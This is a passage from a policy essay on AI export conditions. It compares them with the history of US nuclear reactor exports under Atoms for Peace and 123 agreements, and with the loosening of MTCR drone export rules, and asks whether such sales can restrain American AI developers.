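According to the complementarity claim, selling AI abroad can help spread limits on it. Foreign governments want American AI enough to accept conditions, and each sale makes those conditions more normal. American companies that already meet a standard abroad then have less reason to oppose it at home.

The June episode offers some support for the last step. Anthropic runs the same model for customers everywhere, so a restriction on foreign users also cut off Americans, and the new filter applied to everyone when Fable returned. A safety condition on exports could work the same way. If Commerce promoted only models that had passed a government test, a developer would probably build a single version that could pass, because maintaining a less safe version for Americans would be expensive and hard to defend.

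It matters whom a condition limits. Most existing proposals would keep American technology away from rivals but would not limit what American developers can build.

| Condition | Who proposed or accepted it | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards and audits for data centres | Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, then the American and Emirati governments | The buyer and its American supplier |
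| Checks on where chips are | The UAE; the Gladstone report proposed related technology on the chips | The buyer |
| Only American models, for purposes agreed in advance | IAPS | The buyer |
| Government testing before release | Trump's executive order of June 2, as a voluntary measure | American developers |
| Rules on when Washington may cut off access | Chavez | The American government |
| No use in autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance | Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon | The American armed forces |

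#### Security terms in the Emirati deals

The agreements with the UAE are the clearest example of a deal with conditions. Microsoft and G42 agreed on terms to govern their partnership in 2024, and a later agreement between the US and UAE governments added security standards, audits and joint oversight. Chavez says the terms so far mostly stop the diversion of American technology. In return, the Trump administration promised the UAE continued access to American chips, a promise officials have called "ironclad".

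So buyers will accept fairly intrusive conditions when they want chips badly enough, which supports the first step of the complementarity argument. The United States also agreed to keep supplying chips, but not to limit its own AI.

Commerce requires every package in its export programme to include cybersecurity measures, but not safety testing. A consortium could still offer safety testing, and a buyer could insist on it.

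After the June suspension, a foreign ministry that fears an American kill switch is unlikely to welcome a chip that reports its location to Washington, even if nobody can use the report to turn the chip off. The UAE proposed such a system itself, but few other buyers are as eager for chips.

#### Testing and limits on use

Testing before release is the condition most likely to restrain American developers. Under the June 2 order, they may choose to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before releasing it. The export programme could require this for any package that includes a powerful new model. Foreign hospitals and banks would get some assurance that the model was safe, and developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate.

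Some people in the industry would object that government approval slows American companies while their rivals continue. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything holding back the technology will leave the United States behind. This objection is stronger against a long, unpredictable review than against a 30-day test with known rules. Companies are also under pressure to follow the order, although it is nominally voluntary. Kessler said they now know that his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not comply.

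Limits on use face more resistance from the government itself. Before the June order, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for a contract that barred the use of its models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. American diplomats could still ask a foreign army to accept limits that the Pentagon had refused, but the army could reasonably ask why it should accept them when the Pentagon had not.

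#### Promises to buyers could conflict with safety

Chavez proposes that each deal under the export programme state when the American government could cut off a trusted partner. Companies would also have to offer ways for customers to keep their data and switch suppliers. This is unusual among the proposals because the government would accept a binding limit on its own conduct in return for a sale.

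However, it would restrict the government's power to withdraw AI without restricting what AI Americans build. A promise to keep a service running could even make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model. To address this, Chavez includes an emergency procedure and permits cutoffs for serious security breaches. Those exceptions would have to be broad enough to cover a model that turned out to be dangerous in an unforeseen way, but narrow enough for a buyer to believe the promise. After the June suspensions, few foreign governments would simply trust Washington to judge which cases were emergencies.

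The leverage is also limited because a customer who dislikes the conditions can use a Chinese model, and may prefer a less capable system that nobody can take away. The best opportunity for a bargain is therefore when allies want something only American companies offer.

In the last week of June, American officials could have offered to restore access to the models in return for common rules on testing, which would also have applied to American developers. Allied organisations wanted Mythos back, G7 leaders had just called for cooperation on safety standards, and the State Department was hosting its Pax Silica summit while Fable was still offline. There are no reports that anyone proposed such a deal. Helberg chaired the summit, while Lutnick, in another department, decided who could use the models.

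## Earlier cases: reactor exports and armed drones

Since the 1950s, the United States has sold nuclear reactors and fuel to countries that promise not to use them for weapons, and it later required those countries to admit international inspectors. By contrast, it has loosened its limits on exports of large military drones. It helped write rules against exporting them in 1987, then reinterpreted those rules in 2020 and 2025 so that American companies could sell more.

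### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

At first the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the whole programme secret and effectively banned exports. That year American diplomats also proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should manage nuclear energy everywhere. Under the plan, the United States would keep its nine bombs until the authority had reliable inspections. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to foreign control of its economy, so the talks broke down.

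President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) made a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" address to the UN General Assembly. He invited the nuclear powers to give some of their nuclear material to a new agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The agency was founded in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Eisenhower hoped the scheme would build trust and draw Moscow into talks on arms control. The 1946 plan for a mutual limit had failed seven years before the address, so exports did not displace it.

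The Eisenhower administration was also competing for influence. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* recounts that American officials expected the Soviet Union to start offering nuclear help to other countries and feared a Soviet propaganda victory in the developing world. The White House made much the same argument for AI exports in 2025.

In 1954 Congress allowed companies to sell nuclear technology to countries that promised not to make weapons with it. American power reactors were unlikely to be economic for another decade, so the government had to create much of the demand. It trained foreign scientists and helped friendly countries build small research reactors. Its exhibit at a New Delhi trade fair in late 1955 included a reactor diagram 30 feet high and drew nearly two million Indians.

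### India's two reactors

American officials understood the risk. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired an advisory committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned a State Department adviser that without effective international controls even India would "go into the weapons business" once it had some plutonium.

By then the commission had sold India ten tons of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. The heavy water was for Cirus, a research reactor that Canada was supplying and that was still years from completion. Washington was in a hurry because it feared growing Soviet and Chinese influence in India. The IAEA did not exist yet, so no international inspector could check how India used the reactor.

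The Americans were firmer about a larger power reactor. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, asked for one without the usual safeguards, which he considered almost an insult. American officials would not discuss a sale unless India accepted the safeguards. Between 1954 and 1974 the United States gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants, three-quarters of which went to the country's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur.

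In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Cirus reactor, which had no international inspections, rather than from Tarapur, which did. This is fairly good evidence that inspections helped, because India was the buyer in both cases and the two sites shared a supplier. India said the explosion was peaceful and broke no promise, which showed that a promise of "peaceful use" restricted little unless the term was defined.

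But inspections could not solve the whole problem, because an engineer who learns to handle reactor fuel at an inspected plant can use the same skills at an uninspected one.

### How a sale creates a right to inspect

After the Indian test, the main exporting countries negotiated common rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Congress strengthened section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act through the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978. Before American companies can export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel, the United States must have a "123 agreement" with the recipient's government. The State Department negotiates these agreements with technical help from the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 in force in December 2024, covering 50 countries and other parties.

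Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, set out the legal requirements. For a country without nuclear weapons, a purchase works roughly like this:

1. **The buyer opens its whole civil nuclear programme to the IAEA.** Inspectors may check all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use no American technology.
2. **The State Department assesses the danger.** It writes a public statement explaining how the agreement meets the law's nonproliferation requirements, with a classified annex that it prepares in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence.
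3. **Congress reviews the agreement.** It has 90 days of continuous session, and can stop an ordinary agreement by passing a law against it.
4. **The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides on licences.** An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee that any particular export will go ahead.
5. **Inspectors keep returning.** They compare the buyer's records with the material actually on site, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits.
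6. **The United States can respond to a violation.** If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspections, Washington may demand its material and equipment back. The law also requires it to stop nuclear exports unless the president grants a waiver.

These rights extend beyond the original shipment. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a country can use in a bomb after separating it from the spent fuel. If the United States supplied the reactor, the buyer needs American consent for that separation even if the fuel came from somewhere else. Inspections of what the United States supplied must also continue permanently.

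The buyer of a reactor has a practical reason to comply with the seller's conditions because the reactor needs fresh fuel and spare parts for decades. This gives the seller much more influence than a single delivery of goods would.

The 1978 law also closed the loophole India had used. A buyer must now promise not to use American supplies in any nuclear explosive device, whether or not it calls the device a weapon.

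Governments can still make exceptions. In 2006 Congress exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the rules, from some of the requirements, and a 123 agreement with India took effect two years later. India still had to build a new reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection before it could separate plutonium from American-supplied fuel.

Some experts want every reactor buyer to give up enriching uranium and separating plutonium, since both can produce material for bombs. The law does not require this. The United Arab Emirates agreed to it in 2009, and American officials presented the agreement as a model, but other buyers have mostly been unwilling to go as far. The Emirates' willingness to accept audits in return for AI chips may therefore be a poor guide to what other buyers will accept.

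### Did the exports spread the bomb or slow it?

Critics of Atoms for Peace say it sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association article acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel diverted American help to military purposes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States also sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, to 30 countries under related programmes, and the Soviet Union exported over 11 tons.

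Statistical studies support the critics. *Spreading Temptation*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, uses data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. It finds that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed. The effect was stronger for countries that faced security threats. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* finds that transfers of the most sensitive materials and technology were an important cause of proliferation.

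A correlation like Fuhrmann's has two possible explanations. Civil nuclear help may have made a bomb seem achievable to leaders who had not seriously considered one, or leaders who already wanted a bomb may have asked for civil help as a first step. Both explanations fit the stronger effect among threatened countries. Even if the help only served an existing ambition, it could still have determined whether a country succeeded in building a bomb.

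Defenders of reactor exports argue that the United States got non-proliferation commitments in return. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded governments to join agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Japan, Indonesia and Egypt joined partly for this reason. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to get them and accept inspections, so joining made a secret weapons programme harder to hide and the consequences of being caught more serious.

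The Arms Control Association article also credits the safeguards that began under Atoms for Peace with detecting and stopping attempts to divert civil nuclear material in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. If that is right, the inspections attached to civil nuclear aid stopped more weapons programmes (four) than American exports helped (three). Critics could reply that, without nuclear imports, some of the four countries would have had much less to divert.

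The two sides are partly describing different periods. In the 1950s Washington sold first and enforced its rules loosely, and other suppliers were even looser. By 1978 Washington had much stronger rules, but several countries had already learned what they needed.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) attributes the slower spread of nuclear weapons after 1974 to limits on competition among sellers. When many countries sell reactors, a buyer can play them off against each other and ask for weaker conditions. Great powers can prevent this by jointly restraining the sellers. The United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to do so in the early Cold War, when seven countries got the bomb. They cooperated better after 1974, and only two more countries got it before the Cold War ended. One more country has got it since, and South Africa has given up its weapons.

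These are small numbers, and other things changed as well, including how many countries wanted a bomb. But the theory fits India's case, in which fear of losing a customer to the Soviet bloc led Washington to supply heavy water before anyone could inspect its use. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), a separate study of why governments sell nuclear technology, is also consistent with the theory. It found very little evidence that concern about nonproliferation explained who sold to whom.

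Most of the conditions attached to reactor sales limited the buyer. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 nuclear weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's presidency, while his government was promoting peaceful reactors abroad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from giving nuclear weapons to other countries and requires it to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it does not cap the American arsenal. Reactor sales supported restraint diplomacy by helping to bring countries into the treaty, but they put almost no limits on the seller's own weapons.

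### A missile rule that also covered drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987 with seven governments and now has 35. Its members agree to follow common guidelines for exporting missiles and drones. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors.

The regime's strictest guidelines apply to Category I, which includes complete rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes Richard Speier's case study of the negotiations, which describes how a Pentagon working group chose these numbers in 1983. A specialist at an American weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear power could build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The 300-kilometre figure was based on Korea, the smallest region where such missiles seemed likely to spread.

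Members apply a "strong presumption" against selling Category I items, whatever the buyer wants them for, and may approve a sale only rarely. They do not export the factories that make these items. Less sensitive items belong to Category II, which members consider case by case. Under a "no undercut" policy, members are supposed to refuse any export that another member has already refused, so that they do not compete for sales.

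The regime falls between restraint diplomacy and export controls. It is a negotiated limit that applies to the United States as well as to other countries, but it restricts only exports, so the American armed forces may own any number of large drones.

The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports of drones but not of piloted aircraft. Under its original guidelines, the United States could sell an ally an F-16 fighter, which can carry a nuclear bomb, more easily than a slow surveillance drone.

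### How the State Department reinterpreted the rule

American officials began asking the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime to relax its rules for drones in 2017. In 2018 they proposed treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Some members still objected after more than two years of meetings, and the regime can change its guidelines only by consensus. On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration adopted the change on its own.

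The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Unmanned Aerial Systems Exports* (2020) gave commercial and strategic reasons, saying the old standards hurt American industry, favoured countries outside the regime and left allies with inferior equipment. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, adds that large American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier sales. General Atomics' Predator and Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk were slow enough to qualify under the new speed limit.

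The most detailed defence of the change came from the office of the State Department's under secretary for arms control. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary, argued that a presumption is not a ban, just as courts presume that a defendant is innocent but still convict people on good evidence. He also argued that strict rules were giving the market to sellers who cared less about nonproliferation. The United States would still refuse nearly all sales of cruise missiles and fast combat drones. It would judge every buyer individually and forbid buyers to arm an unarmed drone without permission.

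The argument about presumptions is a correct reading of the guidelines' text. But members were supposed to make exceptions rarely, and in its 2020 policy the United States made one for a whole class of aircraft. Other members could now do the same for whatever they wanted to sell.

Nonproliferation officials kept some influence afterwards. The CSIS paper, which argues for much looser rules, objects that the administration let the State Department's nonproliferation offices write the guidance, and that this caused delays and extra conditions. The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and in January 2025 gave officials more freedom to approve Category I sales to certain partners.

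On September 15, 2025, the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter jet exports. According to Reuters (2025), Marco Rubio approved the change. The White House had made him responsible for AI export strategy less than two months earlier. The department told Congress that it would be "opening new markets for the U.S." (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). An anonymous official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading drone supplier, rather than Turkey and China.

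Saudi Arabia had already asked that spring for more than 100 MQ-9 drones, which include the Reaper. In November the manufacturer, General Atomics, was still negotiating a package of up to 130, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*. The Commerce Department has since eased its own controls on drones and their parts in a rule that took effect on August 13, 2026. The law firm Steptoe says the rule is meant partly to support American industry and partly to recognise that buyers can now get similar technology elsewhere.

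### The critics and the replies

Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center said in 2020 that the new policy would let other countries ignore international limits and put economic benefits ahead of security and human rights. Senator Bob Menendez expected it to send deadly weapons to governments that abuse their people. Kimball notes that Saudi Arabia and the UAE, two likely buyers, had carried out air strikes on civilians in Yemen.

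Supporters reply that American restraint did not stop the spread of armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, counts 18 countries that obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of these bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to just one country. China is not a member of the MTCR but has promised to follow its guidelines. According to Majalla's reprint of the article, China says its export models fall just below the Category I threshold.

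This is a good answer to the claim that American refusals kept armed drones from spreading, but it is less convincing against Menendez, because a government can still decline to supply an abusive army that has other suppliers. American drones may also be better than the alternatives, which is presumably why Saudi Arabia wants more than 100 of them.

Supporters also say that American sales, unlike Chinese ones, come with conditions. The Obama administration's 2015 policy allowed officials to require assurances about how a buyer would use its drones and to include "principles for proper use" in the terms of a sale, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales*. This resembles the nuclear bargain, but a buyer who dislikes the principles can buy drones from another country. Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and CSIS attributes this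 to the MTCR's restrictions on American models.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could justify relaxing them later for missiles with conventional warheads. The warning now looks reasonable, since CSIS has called for a strong presumption in favour of selling long-range missiles to close allies, and a bill in Congress would end the presumption against such sales to NATO members and some other partners. CSIS argues that allies with good conventional missiles will have less reason to build nuclear weapons. That may be true, but it is an argument for abandoning much of the original rule, which goes further than updating a technical threshold.

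Drones were first included because of the danger that hostile countries would turn them into cruise missiles. That danger may have been small, and RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played it down. If the studies were right, the reinterpretations did less damage to nuclear nonproliferation than to the habit of keeping a shared rule even when it reduces sales.

The drone case fits the displacement claim better than anything the State Department has done on AI. The US limited drone exports, officials gave commercial reasons for loosening the limit, and a large customer wanted to buy. But the administration also wanted better-armed partners and less Chinese influence. Arms control staff were not united against the change, since a senior nonproliferation official wrote much of the public case for it.

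### Which conditions hold for AI

Competition matters in the histories of both reactor and drone exports, but the nuclear rules had other advantages. AI chips share more of those advantages than AI models do.

| Condition | Reactors and fuel | Large drones | Advanced AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival sellers | Several, but the superpowers came to restrain them | Several, including China and Turkey | Few | Many, including Chinese developers who publish their models |
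| Continuing need for the seller | Fuel and parts for decades | Parts and maintenance | Replacements every few years | Constant for a hosted model, none for a downloaded one |
| Something to inspect | Material that inspectors can measure | Aircraft that they can count | Chips and data centres | Files that anyone can copy |
| International rules | A treaty and a permanent inspectorate | Voluntary guidelines | National export controls | No binding treaty on dangerous abilities |

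Chips resemble reactors in some important ways. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need a building with a lot of electricity. A government that wants tens of thousands of chips might accept inspectors in return, as the UAE has accepted audits.

Reactor exports are an imperfect precedent for chip exports. A reactor stops without fuel, while a chip keeps working even if relations between its maker and the buyer break down. Inspectors who find uranium still in its sealed container know it isn't in a bomb, but confirming that every chip is in its rack doesn't tell them what the chips have been computing.

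When models run on American servers, the seller also keeps leverage over the buyer after the sale, as the suspension of Fable and Mythos showed, but hosting gives no one a right to inspect.

Downloadable models are much more like drones than reactors, and in one respect harder to control. China has to build each drone it sells, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can demand them back. Conditions on American models would therefore work only for abilities that open models have not yet matched.

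The nuclear precedent suggests that the United States would need China's help to keep such conditions in place. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained sellers because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The United States and China may both want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, and they have already agreed on an alert channel. But both promote their own AI abroad, and open models are one of the main attractions of Chinese AI for customers. Gheorghe expects even the nuclear market to become harder to regulate as power spreads among more great powers.

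A numerical limit on AI could also go out of date, as the MTCR's did. The 500-kilogram threshold was a sensible way to identify a nuclear missile in 1987, but it later covered aircraft that its drafters did not have in mind. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would instead miss more and more capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ford prefers rules about harmful effects to rules about particular technologies. Such rules stay relevant longer, but inspectors find them harder to check than a number. Negotiators could keep a number and revise it regularly, as long as no single member could block the revision.

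The comparison with reactor exports fails most clearly over who needs to be restrained. Nuclear exporters worried about what buyers would do, since those that had bombs meant to keep them. Many AI safety advocates worry at least as much about the companies that build the most powerful models, and most of those companies are American. An exact copy of the 123 agreements for AI would put inspectors in data centres in Jakarta but not in Texas. Restraining American developers would require the United States to accept inspections at home, which its reactor customers never had the power to demand.

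AI also has no obvious equivalent of an enrichment plant. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so a negotiator can offer the reactor and withhold the dangerous technology. But the same AI model can find software flaws for owners to fix or for criminals to exploit. A seller can filter requests, as Anthropic does, but a buyer with a copy of the model can remove the filter.

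The nuclear rules took 25 years to develop, from Eisenhower's speech to the 1978 law. The United States could tighten its terms late because its customers still needed American fuel. It could do the same with customers for hosted AI models, and to some extent with chip customers, who will want newer chips, but not with customers who had already downloaded a model.
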